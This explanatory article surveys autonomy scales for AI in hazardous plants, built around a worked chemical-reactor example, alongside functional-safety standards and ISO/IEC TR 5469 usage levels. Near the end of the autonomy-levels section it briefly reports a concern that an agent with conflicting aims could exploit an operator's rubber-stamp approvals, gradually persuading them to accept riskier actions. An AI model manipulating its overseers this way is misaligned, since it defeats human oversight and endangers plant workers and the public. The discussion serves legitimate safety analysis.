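# Autonomy levels for AI in hazardous industries, and what fixing them at design time leaves out

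## How hazardous plants are controlled and protected, and where AI enters

An autonomy level describes how far an artificial intelligence (AI) system decides and acts without a person. Regulators, standards bodies and plant operators use these levels in industries where a fault can kill people or poison land and water, including chemicals, oil and gas, and nuclear power. The levels range from software that only advises, through software that needs a person's approval before it acts, to software that controls valves and motors directly.

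Hazardous industries had a grading system long before they used machine learning. It comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that must work correctly for a plant to stay safe. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover most of this field: IEC 61508, for electrical and programmable safety equipment in any industry, and IEC 61511, for process plants such as refineries. The grade in these standards describes how reliably a protective function has to work, whereas an autonomy level describes how much the AI does alone. Engineers normally set both at design time, before the system enters service, but the plant, its crew and sometimes the AI itself keep changing at runtime.

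### A reactor and its safeguards

An exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, can be run in a stirred steel vessel. A pump slowly feeds one liquid into another, with which it reacts, and cooling water runs through a jacket around the vessel. As the temperature rises, the reaction gives off heat at a rate that climbs roughly exponentially, while the jacket removes heat only in proportion to the temperature difference between the contents and the water. Above some temperature, the reaction produces heat faster than the jacket can remove it. The contents then keep getting hotter, which chemical engineers call a runaway, and the pressure can burst the vessel.

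During normal operation, a temperature controller keeps the reactor well below that point. It repeatedly reads a sensor, compares the reading with a target and adjusts the cooling-water valve, without anyone approving the adjustments. Such controllers commonly use a PID formula, which computes the valve position from the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. The control is closed-loop because each valve movement affects the next temperature reading. The controller is not AI, because an engineer chose the formula and tuned its three constants.

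Loops like this one make up the basic process control system, which keeps a plant at its operating targets. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), since replaced, defined it as a system that makes the process run in the desired manner but performs no protective function with a claimed safety integrity level.

If the temperature drifts upward anyway, an alarm sounds in the control room and an operator can open the water valve by hand or cut the feed. According to *Control systems*, a technical note from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, alarms do not normally count as safety equipment, but they help operators reduce how often the protection has to act. Where a plant does rely on an alarm for safety, the note calls for a simple written response that never varies, training in that response, a display that stays in view while the alarm is active, and a check that the operator's workload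 allows them to respond.

The safety instrumented system acts automatically at a second setting, above the alarm temperature. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides such a system into sensors, a logic solver that compares their readings with a limit, and final elements, such as valves, that do the physical work. Engineers mark the alarm setting "high" and the second setting, called the trip, "high high". On the reactor, the trip closes the feed valve. The last defences are physical and need no electronics, such as a relief valve that opens under pressure or a bund, the low wall that contains a spill.

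The IEC calls each of these a protection layer, its general term for an independent mechanism that reduces risk. Independence requires keeping control and protection separate because, as Lundteigen points out, the upset may begin in the control system's own hardware or software. If one computer both regulated the temperature and tripped the feed, the fault that started the deviation could also disable the response to it. Each protective system therefore needs its own sensors, logic and final elements, though practice is sometimes looser. Lundteigen describes offshore platforms where two shutdown systems share a valve but operate it through separate solenoids, and calls that independence partial. HSE extends the concern to shared power supplies, cable routes and even maintenance staff, since one technician can miscalibrate two instruments in the same way.

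Some systems cannot make this separation. Lundteigen notes that railway signalling has no separate control layer, because a failure of normal operation can itself mean an immediate loss of safety. Process plants have the advantage of a safe state to fall back on.

### Hazard, demand and the time available

The standards give everyday words narrower meanings. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the heat that the reactor's contents can release. A hazardous event is one that may result in harm, such as the vessel bursting. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), using wording from IEC 61508, defines a safety function as one intended to achieve or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". Closing the feed valve when the temperature passes the trip setting is a safety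 function against bursting. It would do nothing about a leak from the feed pipe, which needs its own safety function.

A safe state is a condition of the plant in which the hazardous event cannot develop. The reactor is in a safe state when its feed valve is closed and its temperature is falling, but only if little unreacted liquid has built up in the vessel, because liquid already inside will go on reacting. Other equipment has no safe state of this kind. *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a report that the assurance company DNV wrote for Norway's offshore safety regulator, gives the example of dynamic positioning, the system of thrusters that holds a drilling rig over its well. Switching it off does not make the rig safe, so a second, independent control function has to take over.

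The demand rate is how often a protective function has to act, usually expressed per year. Each time the temperature reaches the trip setting counts as one demand on the trip. Process safety time is the time from the start of a dangerous deviation to the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. The whole protective response has to fit within that time, including the sensor's lag, the logic and the closing of the valve. Operators need longer than a trip does because they have to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and act. If a reaction is so fast that only the trip can act in time, an alarm on that reactor does not reduce the risk, however well trained the crew is.

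### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four bands, SIL 1 to SIL 4, by how reliably they must work. For a function needed no more than once a year, engineers measure reliability by the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails when it is needed. For a function needed more often or continuously, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, reproduces the bands from the 2010 edition of the standard.

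| Level | Low demand: average PFD | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to under 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to under 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to under 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ |

A SIL 2 trip on low demand thus fails between once in a hundred and once in a thousand calls. Most protection systems on chemical plants belong in this column. A failed low-demand trip does no harm until something else goes wrong. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reprints an explanation by IEC, lists burner control in furnaces and fly-by-wire aircraft controls as examples for the other column, where a dangerous failure leads directly to a hazard unless another safeguard prevents it.

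The boundary at one demand a year has some basis in arithmetic. Suppose that a trip develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of 0.01 a year and that technicians test it once a year. A fault lies undiscovered for six months on average, so the trip is out of action for 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of the time, which is its PFD. (Testing it half as often doubles the PFD, which is why HSE wants every quoted SIL to come with its test interval.) The rate of hazardous events is the demand rate times the PFD. At two demands a year this reaches 0.01, the same as the rate at which the trip develops faults. Above two demands a year, the formula gives too high a figure, because the trip cannot let through more accidents than it has failures. For frequent demands the failure rate is the better estimate. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level*, also an IEC extract, accordingly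 equates the hazard rate in high or continuous demand with the rate of dangerous failures.

The two columns also agree at the boundary of one demand a year. At that rate, a PFD of 10⁻³ allows 10⁻³ hazardous events a year, which over 8,760 hours is about 10⁻⁷ an hour.

### The baseline sum

Engineers use layer of protection analysis to estimate how often a hazardous event will get past all the safeguards. They multiply the frequency of the initiating fault by each independent protection layer's probability of failure. Illustrative figures for the reactor are 0.1 dangerous deviations a year, a probability of 0.1 that the operator fails to correct one after the alarm, and a PFD of 0.005 for a SIL 2 trip.

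0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005 per year

The cooling fails dangerously about once in ten years. The operator deals with nine in ten of these failures, so the trip faces a demand about once in a hundred years, far below the low-demand limit. The trip is out of action for one demand in two hundred. The hazardous event should therefore occur about once in 20,000 years at each reactor, or once every twenty years across a company with a thousand such reactors. This calculation does not include the reduction in risk from a relief valve or from the chance that nobody is standing nearby.

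The three inputs are all ordinary. HSE does not allow a claim of fewer than 10⁻⁵ failures an hour, or about 0.09 a year, for a control system outside the safety standards, and it gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator fails to take the correct action. Both figures are cautious conventions more than measurements. In *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, Beedle (2020) draws on twenty years of such studies and observes that if each control loop really failed dangerously 0.1 times a year, a complex with 200 loops would see a dangerous failure every couple of weeks. From informal checks against plant experience, he places that rate towards the high end of what really happens. He also reports that companies usually set the target for a single hazardous event between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ a year, so the reactor's 5 × 10⁻⁵ would meet some companies' targets but not others.

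The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently of one another and of the fault that started the deviation. The IEC calls the opposite case dependent failure, in which the joint probability is not the simple product of the separate ones. A designer could easily create this dependence by accident, for example by having the alarm read the cooling loop's own sensor. If that sensor drifted low, the controller would close the water valve on a reactor that was too hot, and the alarm would stay silent. In Beedle's worked example of a vessel that can overfill, the high-level alarm is part of the loop whose failure causes the overfilling, so he gives it no credit against that failure. Treating the reactor's alarm the same way would make the reactor's result ten times worse. The baseline therefore assumes that the alarm and the trip each have their own sensor.

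Deciding how much independence is enough takes judgement. Beedle thinks analysts can apply the independence rule too strictly. He argues that two loops in the same control system are very unlikely to fail together if they use separate input and output cards. In his example, crediting the second loop would lower the required trip from SIL 2 to SIL 1. His argument is reasonable for wiring and circuit boards, whose faults are mostly local, but it is harder to defend when two functions share a program or a model.

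### Random and systematic failure

The trip's PFD of 0.005 covers only failures of equipment that wears out, which IEC calls random hardware failures. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick or a transmitter will degrade, but engineers can estimate the failure rate from many similar parts. Systematic failures, by contrast, follow deterministically from a cause, such as a mistake in the design or the operating procedures, and go away only when somebody corrects that cause.

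If an engineer sets a reactor's trip at a temperature suited to last year's catalyst, and the reaction runs away sooner with this year's, the trip will come too late every time, even though the sensor, logic and valve all work perfectly. A second trip of the same design would also come too late. HSE therefore lists different defences for random and systematic failures. Spare hardware, automatic diagnostics and regular testing protect against random failures. Protection against systematic failures, such as this one, comes from disciplined management of the system from specification to modification, from independence, and from diversity, which means using two devices that do the same job in different ways.

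Software does not wear out, so its own errors are all systematic. ISO/IEC recount that functional safety dealt mainly with random hardware failures before programmable systems, and that attention shifted to errors people introduce during design and development when safety functions moved into software. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to quantify these errors. Markussen and colleagues explain that the faults lie dormant until a particular combination or sequence of inputs arrives, that there are far too many possible combinations to test, and that there is no agreed way to calculate how many faults a program contains or how likely the triggering inputs are. Years of trouble-free service are weaker evidence than they seem, because the software may still receive inputs it has not had before.

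The standards deal with this by prescribing how people must develop safety software, with stricter rules at higher SILs, and then treating the remaining chance of software failure as negligible compared with the calculated hardware figure. Markussen and colleagues concede that this simplification is open to criticism and defend it only for lack of a better alternative. The 0.005 therefore doesn't account for programming errors. It relies on the assumption that the development process kept them rare, which is plausible for a trip whose logic just compares a temperature with a limit.

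A trained model fits that assumption poorly. Its behaviour comes largely from data rather than from a specification that engineers can check the code against, and ISO/IEC conclude that the existing catalogue of measures against systematic failure needs extending. The data may also be scarcest for the most dangerous conditions, because a well-run reactor produces years of ordinary readings and hardly any runaways. Sources disagree about how different this makes AI from other software. Markussen and colleagues regard AI as often only a special case of an old problem, to which the old strategy of independent barriers still applies. In *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, Belliardi (2026), who is secretary of the IEC committee for this field but writes in a personal capacity, sees a larger difference because the same inputs can produce different outputs, some incidents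 may be impossible to reproduce, and a repair may mean retraining the whole model.

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on nuclear control rooms, Bye (2026) distinguishes machine-learning controllers from large language models. Engineers can to some extent validate that a machine-learning controller gives the same output for the same input, and can then treat it much like other software. Large language models, which generate text, can invent answers, and a system that is right 94% of the time is of little use in a field that works with failure rates around 10⁻⁶.

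### Where AI enters

Four labels cover the ways in which an AI can take part in running a plant, though official scales divide the range more finely.

- Advisory: the AI informs or recommends; a person decides and carries out the action.
- Human-in-the-loop: the AI prepares an action that takes effect only when a person approves it.
- Semi-autonomous: the AI acts by itself within set limits while a person supervises and can intervene.
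- Closed-loop AI: the AI reads the plant and changes it continuously, with no approval step.

On the reactor, an advisory AI might be a model trained on past batches that forecasts the temperature and recommends a slower feed. The operator reads the recommendation, decides what to do and types in the new rate. The model sends no signal to any valve. In the human-in-the-loop version, the model enters the new feed rate in the control system as a pending change, and the operator presses a button to accept it. The equipment is nearly the same, but the operator now judges a change that has already been prepared instead of working it out and entering it themselves.

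A semi-autonomous AI changes the feed rate and target temperature on its own, within a range the plant's engineers have fixed, while the operator watches and can return the reactor to manual. Under closed-loop AI, a trained network replaces the PID controller and moves the cooling-water valve itself. Bye describes a similar case from the chemical industry, where a machine-learning agent took over control of a tank's level because a classic PID controller could not control it. The agent reportedly worked perfectly once trained. For a nuclear plant, he would want such a controller limited to a few known inputs and outputs, so that engineers could test it for exactly that use, and backed up by a separate safety system.

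In all four arrangements the trip is unchanged and keeps its own sensor, logic and means of stopping the feed. The arrangements differ in how an AI error reaches the reactor. Under closed-loop AI, the error goes straight to the water valve. With an advisory system it passes through the operator, but a wrong recommendation that the operator follows heats the vessel just as a wrong valve command would. Markussen and colleagues make the same point about drilling and lifting, where bad advice can leave a process in an unwanted state and, if no alarm goes off, only an operator who understands the process well will notice. The AI can also affect the operator's part in the risk calculation, because if the crew consults the same model to make sense of an alarm, the person and the machine no longer fail independently.

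Markussen and colleagues expected AI to spread first through documents, computer code and advice, such as predicting which machine will need maintenance. They expected AI to take on control in the longer term, in work such as lifting and drilling, and full autonomy to start where little can go wrong, as with underwater inspection vehicles. The separation of control from protection helps to explain this order. The standards assume that ordinary control will sometimes fail and that independent barriers will deal with the result, so they impose no strict rules for developing control software. An AI can therefore enter the control system with a fairly light burden of proof. An AI inside the trip would have to meet the full requirements for safety software, and Markussen and colleagues saw no gain that would justify adding complexity to such simple logic. They did not expect this soon, although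 they could imagine an AI triggering a safety function where only a person can today.

As a condition of that lighter burden, HSE requires designers to account for failures in ordinary control equipment that can raise the demand rate on the protection. An AI that moves the water valve is this kind of equipment. Rules written for AI are still being developed. In May 2026, Belliardi listed the third edition of IEC 61508 and a new series on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC 22440, as work in progress, and noted that AI in manufacturing has to meet the current standards in the meantime.

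## The case for classifying AI by how far it acts without a person

Ranking systems by how much they do without a person predates industrial machine learning. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater equipment. In the version later writers usually reproduce, the computer offers no help at level 1, lists all the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. From level 7 to level 9 it acts by itself. It always informs the person afterward at level 7, does so only on request at level 8, and does so only if its program determines that it should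 at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 would matter on the reactor. If the AI prepares a higher feed rate while the operator is away from the screen, nothing happens at level 5, but at level 6 the new rate takes effect when the time runs out. The outcomes differ in this way even if the model and the display are identical.

The other influential scale is J3016, which the engineering standards body SAE International first published for cars in 2014. Its levels run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive anywhere a person could. Up to level 2, the driver has to watch the road all the time. At level 3, the car watches the road, but the driver must take over on request. At level 4, the car can bring itself to a safe stop without help, though only in the conditions its makers designed it for.

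Industrial documents borrow from this model. ISO/IEC list levels of automation with the same six names as the driving scale, from "no automation" to "full automation". In *AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration*, a presentation to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission workshop, Dennis (2023) credits the graphics of his chart of autonomy levels to a magazine article on driverless cars. ABB and Yokogawa, which supply control systems to process plants, have published their own scales, which also run from 0 to 5. The comparison with driving has limits, however. A car has one driver with one task, while a control-room operator watches many loops at once. A car can usually stop at the roadside, but a drilling rig that depends on its thrusters has no equivalent.

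### Scales for hazardous industry

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drew up its scale to prepare staff for licence applications involving AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) calls the levels "notional" and defines them as follows.

- Level 0: no AI.
- Level 1, insight: AI helps people decide, through optimisation, operational guidance or business automation that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control.
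- Level 2, collaboration: AI makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control, and a person vets them and carries them out.
- Level 3, operation: AI makes decisions and conducts operations that could affect safety, security or control, while a person oversees it.
- Level 4, fully autonomous: AI operates, controls and adapts without relying on human intervention or oversight.

The NRC distinguishes autonomy from automation. A protection system that shuts a reactor down when a measurement passes a limit is automation, because people wrote the rule in advance. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. The trip on the chemical reactor is therefore at level 0, even though it acts without approval and overrides everyone else's actions. An NRC level measures how much freedom the AI has, not how independently other machinery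 acts.

The levels also combine two measurements. From level 2 upwards, each step reduces the person's part, but between levels 1 and 2 the person's part stays the same and the possible consequence changes. A model that recommends a faster feed, which could overheat the reactor, belongs at level 2. The same model belongs at level 1 when it recommends when to reorder raw material, even though the operator makes the decision in both cases. An AI that places the order by itself also seems to belong at level 1, since NRC puts business automation there, although the level's heading describes human decision-making.

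NRC's levels combine two measurements, autonomy and effect on safety. An AI can advise, act under supervision or act without supervision, and its output either could or could not affect safety, which makes six combinations. NRC gives a separate level to each of the three that could affect safety and puts the other three in level 1. This suits a regulator with little interest in harmless software, but it makes the link between level and risk partly true by definition, because level 1 contains only uses that cannot affect safety.

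In a September 2023 presentation, Dennis, a data scientist at the NRC, listed autonomy as one of eight characteristics that might bear on a regulator's decision. The others were safety significance, security, explainability, how often the model changes, whether the activity is regulated, what kind of approval it needs, and how much experience there is with using AI in this way. He called the autonomy levels a starting point and suggested that several characteristics together might determine how deeply the regulator reviews an application.

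In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the consultancy Adelard proposed a four-level scale that depends more purely on what the AI does. The first two levels, information and advice, are grouped as "no action". At the information level, an AI might retrieve documents or summarise plant data, which the operator then interprets. At the advice level, it suggests actions, which the operator has to review and actively accept. The other two levels, limited control and full autonomy, are grouped as "action". Limited control covers simple, narrow decisions, such as moving a single actuator or changing a setting up to a fixed limit, while an operator keeps some oversight and can intervene or veto an action. The line between advice and limited control thus resembles Sheridan and Verplank's step from approval to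 veto. A fully autonomous AI plans complex sequences of actions across several interdependent systems, probably with little oversight.

ISO/IEC took its automation table from ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology. In its version, "assistance" means the system helps an operator. Under "partial automation", some sub-functions run by themselves while an outside agent, normally a person, keeps control of the whole. Under "conditional automation", the system performs a specific task continuously, with the agent ready to take over. Under "high automation", it performs parts of its mission without outside intervention, and under "full automation", the entire mission. The highest level, "autonomy", applies only to a system that can change its own goals or the domain in which it operates. By this definition, an AI that runs a whole reactor for years without help is not autonomous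 if it keeps to the temperature target its engineers set.

Software agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, have their own scales. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to work without its user. They name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that the level is a design choice, they vary only the role while the same model, with the same tools, researches the economic impact of generative AI. An operator does the planning while the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives directions but cannot take over. The agent contacts an approver only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs permission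 for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

### Where the scales fail to match

The four labels used for the reactor, from advisory to closed-loop AI, correspond only roughly to these scales.

| Label | NRC | Adelard | ISO/IEC | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Level 1 if the advice cannot affect safety, level 2 if it can | Information or advice | Assistance | User as operator |
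| Human-in-the-loop | No exact match; at level 2 the person also carries out the action | Advice | No match; no level includes an approval step | No single match; approval occurs with the user as operator and as approver |
| Semi-autonomous | Level 3 | Limited control | Partial or conditional automation | Roughly, user as collaborator or consultant |
| Closed-loop AI | Level 3 with oversight, level 4 without | Limited control for one valve, full autonomy for several linked systems | High or full automation | No exact match; an observer has only an off-switch |

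Human-in-the-loop fits these levels worst, which is a problem because it is probably the arrangement companies promise most often. Suppose an operator presses a button to accept the AI's new feed rate, and the software makes the change. This falls somewhere between NRC's level 2, where a person carries out the recommendation, and level 3, where the algorithm makes the decision. Adelard's advice level doesn't distinguish between accepting a prepared change and typing in the new rate, although the two differ in how much the operator has to think.

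Closed-loop AI causes a different problem because Adelard's scale measures the reach of an AI's actions more than their frequency. A neural network that moves the cooling-water valve every second, with no approval step, would fall under the limited control level because it has only one actuator. An AI that changes one setting a day would share that level, although an operator has far more opportunity to catch its changes.

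The term human-in-the-loop has several meanings. Adelard apply it to highly autonomous systems in which a person mediates "all or key decisions". An AI that makes most decisions alone and refers a few important ones to a person would qualify. They use human-in-command for an AI that acts only on request and only on specified tasks. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), applies human-in-the-loop wherever people take an active part in the decision and can evaluate the AI's response, which would include a purely advisory system. It uses human-on-the-loop if people only monitor and supervise. ISO/IEC use human-in-the-loop more loosely for people who oversee a system's actions, and describe a human supervisor as someone who either acknowledges its decisions or intervenes in critical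 situations.

A supplier could truthfully describe three different products for the reactor as having a human in the loop: one that displays a recommended feed rate, one that applies the recommended rate only after the operator accepts it, and one that changes the rate itself but refers large increases to the operator. If the operator stopped paying attention, the first two would leave the rate unchanged and the third would keep making small changes. A regulator would need to know which product the supplier meant before relying on the phrase.

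The meaning of "fully autonomous" also varies. The IAEA compares the NRC's AI levels with an older set in NUREG-0700, the NRC's guidelines for reviewing control-room design. The older levels run from fully manual at level 1 to autonomous operation at level 5, where people still monitor the plant and can step in as a backup. At level 4 of the AI scale, no person intervenes. The NRC thus uses nearly the same words for plants with and without a human backup.

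### Why regulators want levels

The main argument for grading AI by autonomy is that an AI with more authority to act should get more scrutiny. The NRC reasons that higher levels depend less on human intervention or oversight and so "may require greater regulatory scrutiny". Adelard argues that the more an AI can plan and control, the more possible actions engineers have to consider, and the harder it becomes to relate the system's inputs to its behaviour. Suppose a reactor's water valve has 100 settings. An AI that moves only this valve has 100 possible outputs, and engineers can study the worst of them closely, such as a fully shut valve. If the AI controls ten valves and pumps with 100 settings each, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations, even ignoring the order of the moves.

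Limiting an AI's output makes the AI easier to analyse but doesn't make it predictable. At the level of limited control, Adelard think engineers could list the main ways the AI might fail, such as missing an event, raising a false alarm or giving too high or too low a value. Predicting when it will fail is much harder, because a small change in the input can cause a large one in the output. For example, noise on a steady temperature reading might make the valve swing back and forth. At full autonomy, Adelard doubt that engineers could identify all the possible actions, let alone decide which are safe. A monitor could then react only once the plant was already in an unsafe state. Adelard expect full autonomy only in uses with no safety significance, or where something outside the AI restricts it, as with a robot in an enclosed space.

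Classifying AI by autonomy is also practical because engineers can establish autonomy from the design, unlike most other properties of an AI, such as its failure rate. The drawings show whether a signal runs from the model to the water valve and whether the operator has to approve it. The IAEA wants developers to settle the level of autonomy from the start of development because it can affect safety, ethics and regulation. A company can then find out what a regulator will expect before it pays for the model.

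Levels would also give people in different organisations a common language. Dennis told the workshop that a common understanding of the levels was key to regulatory readiness. There are signs that such an understanding is developing. Adelard describe their levels as similar to NRC's, and IAEA use NRC's levels as the reference point for a publication with contributors from plant operators, suppliers, laboratories and regulators in many countries. The conflicting meanings of human-in-the-loop show that much work remains, but they are a reason to settle the definitions and only a weak argument against having levels.

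Levels let plant operators adopt AI in stages, which is probably the argument that matters most to them. In one route that IAEA describe, an AI intended to run by itself eventually starts by making recommendations alongside normal operation. As experience accumulates, it takes on more responsibility under human oversight, and if it performs well it may become fully autonomous. IAEA say the operator should document this plan and how it will measure performance at each stage. They also summarise a trial by UK regulators of hypothetical AI uses, which led to similar advice to introduce AI gradually. Adelard apply the idea to the safety case. They recommend that any framework for assuring AI begin by developing and testing methods for levels up to limited control, before anyone attempts full autonomy. They also suggest starting with equipment that has no safety role.

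A staged approach to the reactor might keep the AI as an adviser for a year, then let it adjust the feed within 2% of the operator's setting, and later within 10%. At each stage the company would learn something while an error could do only limited damage. But evidence from one stage only partly applies to the next. While the AI is an adviser, the operator rejects its worst recommendations, so the plant never enters the conditions they would have caused. Once the AI controls the feed, its own errors affect the readings it uses for its next decision. A year of good advice therefore shows little about how well the AI would recover from its own mistakes. The company would learn more from the trial at 2% than from a longer period of advice, provided that it measures recovery from disturbances as well as ordinary running.

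### Certificates that cap the level

Feng and colleagues propose enforcing levels through a third party, such as a government agency, a non-profit or a company, which would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover a particular combination of model, instructions and tools in a particular environment. To obtain one, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. They model the autonomy case on the safety case, in which a developer argues from evidence that a system is safe in its intended setting. The certifier would run its own private tests before deciding. If the developer later changed the agent's tools or environment, the certificate would become invalid and the developer would have to renew it, perhaps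 by a quicker procedure for minor changes.

Their examples come from office work, and they do not discuss industrial plants. Even so, the proposal would fit hazardous industries fairly well, since operators there already defend designs with evidence and review them after modifications. A certificate for the reactor's AI might allow it to recommend feed rates but not set them, and would lapse if someone connected the AI to the valve controls. This would prevent a common kind of gradual expansion, in which a company installs software to give advice and later gives it control without a new review.

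The proposed test for measuring an agent's level is less convincing for a hazardous plant. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches the required success rate, it gets the highest level. Otherwise, the evaluator allows progressively more help from a user until the agent succeeds, and sets the level by how much help it needed. The test is meant to measure autonomy separately from capability, but the result depends on both. An agent could receive a low level because its designers made it ask permission, or because it made so many mistakes that the user had to step in. The first agent might be acceptable on a hazardous plant, but the second should not be there. The certifier would also need to check directly whether the agent can act without permission.

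Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, including through tools. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but checks with its user before acting has low autonomy and high agency. Both properties matter in a plant, because a certificate based only on autonomy could give the same rating to an advisory AI and an AI with access to every valve, as long as both asked before acting.

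### What the levels take for granted

All of these uses depend on risk rising with the level. This is reasonable when everything else stays the same, because taking away a competent supervisor removes a safeguard for a given model on a given valve. But a system at a higher level is not necessarily more dangerous than a different system at a lower one. An AI that moves the cooling valve by itself between two positions, both safe in all conditions, poses less danger than one that advises engineers on the temperature at which the trip should act. Adelard accordingly treats the criticality of the function as a separate factor from autonomy when considering how much human oversight a system needs. The IAEA likewise describes overall risk as a combination of the application's own risk and the way the AI is deployed.

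Risk can even rise when a person takes over. ISO/IEC give the example of an automated car that slows down because it has detected black ice. The driver takes control because they don't see the ice and can't understand why the car is driving slowly. Feng and colleagues allow that people might make the result worse when the information is too complex for them to follow. They still think the risks of their highest level of autonomy may exceed the benefits in most cases.

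Assigning a single level also assumes that a system does only one kind of thing. One model on the reactor could summarise alarms, which Adelard would class as information, recommend a feed rate (advice) and trim the cooling within fixed limits (limited control). Adelard acknowledges that a system "may not fully align with a single category", particularly when one model performs several functions. The cautious response is to classify the whole system by the highest level any of its functions reaches. The regulator would then concentrate on the small cooling adjustments, although a misleading alarm summary might be the greater danger. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) graded each stage of a task separately, from gathering information to carrying out the action.

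The scales also do not show whether a person can intervene in time. The difference between NRC's levels 3 and 4 is human oversight. If the reactor can run away before an operator could respond, oversight cannot prevent it, and the two levels carry the same risk from that event. An operator with enough time still needs a reason to doubt the AI. Adelard expect that operators will be unable to check results systematically when an AI processes very large amounts of data, and that failures will become harder to detect as autonomy increases. ISO/IEC warn that having humans in the loop "sometimes … does not reduce such risks to a suitable level". The scales describe the role designers give the operator, and evidence about how well operators perform it has to come from elsewhere.

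The division between advice and action is weaker than it looks for a similar reason. Adelard classify information and advice as "no action", but they also point out that an AI with no connection to a safety function can still influence the people who operate it. Suppose, for illustration, that one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous. An operator who catches nine out of ten of these lets through one in 10,000, while an operator who accepts everything lets through one in 1,000, the same as if the AI controlled the valve itself. IAEA say of an operator who accepts every recommendation that "the human is not serving their function as a backstop". Feng and colleagues make the same point about two agents that try to earn money, one acting alone and one needing permission. If a user can enable the second with a simple approval, the risks are similar, even though a test without a user would show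 only the first to be capable of the task.

Finally, a level chosen during design is useful only if it still describes the system in service. Feng and colleagues deal with deliberate changes by making the certificate lapse, which works when a developer adds a tool, because the developer knows about it. But a drifting sensor or a new catalyst in the reactor may affect the AI's performance without anyone thinking of it as a change to the AI. The IAEA recommends assessing performance throughout the system's life and lists changing the level of autonomy as one possible response to a decline.

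The operator's behaviour can change too. Feng and colleagues worry that approval will turn into "meaningless rubber stamping" as users lose interest, and that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit this by gradually persuading the user to approve riskier actions. A crew that examined every proposed feed rate in the first month might, by the end of the year, accept each one within a second. The AI would then in practice be setting the feed rate, even though the software, the approval button and the certificate were unchanged.

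## The case for classifying AI by its part in the safety function

Autonomy levels are based on what the operator does, whereas functional-safety engineers start from the plant's risk calculation and ask which of its figures depend on the AI. For the reactor, the calculation relies on the operator to correct nine in ten dangerous deviations after the alarm, and on the trip to close the feed valve 995 times in 1,000. An AI that recommends feed rates contributes directly to neither figure. Even if the crew accepts its recommendations unread, the trip still has the same task and target. An AI inside the trip can affect the second figure, even if it only reports on the condition of a sensor, because the trip may miss its target when the report is wrong.

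On this view, regulators should classify an AI by the risk reduction that the plant claims from it, whether the AI or a person takes the final action. The principle is older than AI. HSE counts a control system as safety-related if it either significantly reduces the risk from a hazard and, with other measures, brings the overall risk down to a tolerable level, or is needed for the equipment to reach or stay in a safe state. The safety-related system then includes everything that the safety function needs, including utilities such as electricity, so it also includes any AI that the function needs, however little the AI does on its own.

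### The usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, turns this principle into a classification. One of its two scales, the usage level, runs from A1 to D and describes the part the AI plays in or near a safety function.

- A1: the AI is in the safety system, and the safety function can make automated decisions with it.
- A2: the AI is in the safety system but cannot make the function's decisions. A diagnostic is the usual example.
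- B1: engineers use the AI only while developing the safety system, and the function they develop with it can make automated decisions.
- B2: engineers use the AI only during development, and the function cannot make automated decisions.
- C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- D: the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because the design separates the two sufficiently and controls the AI's behaviour.

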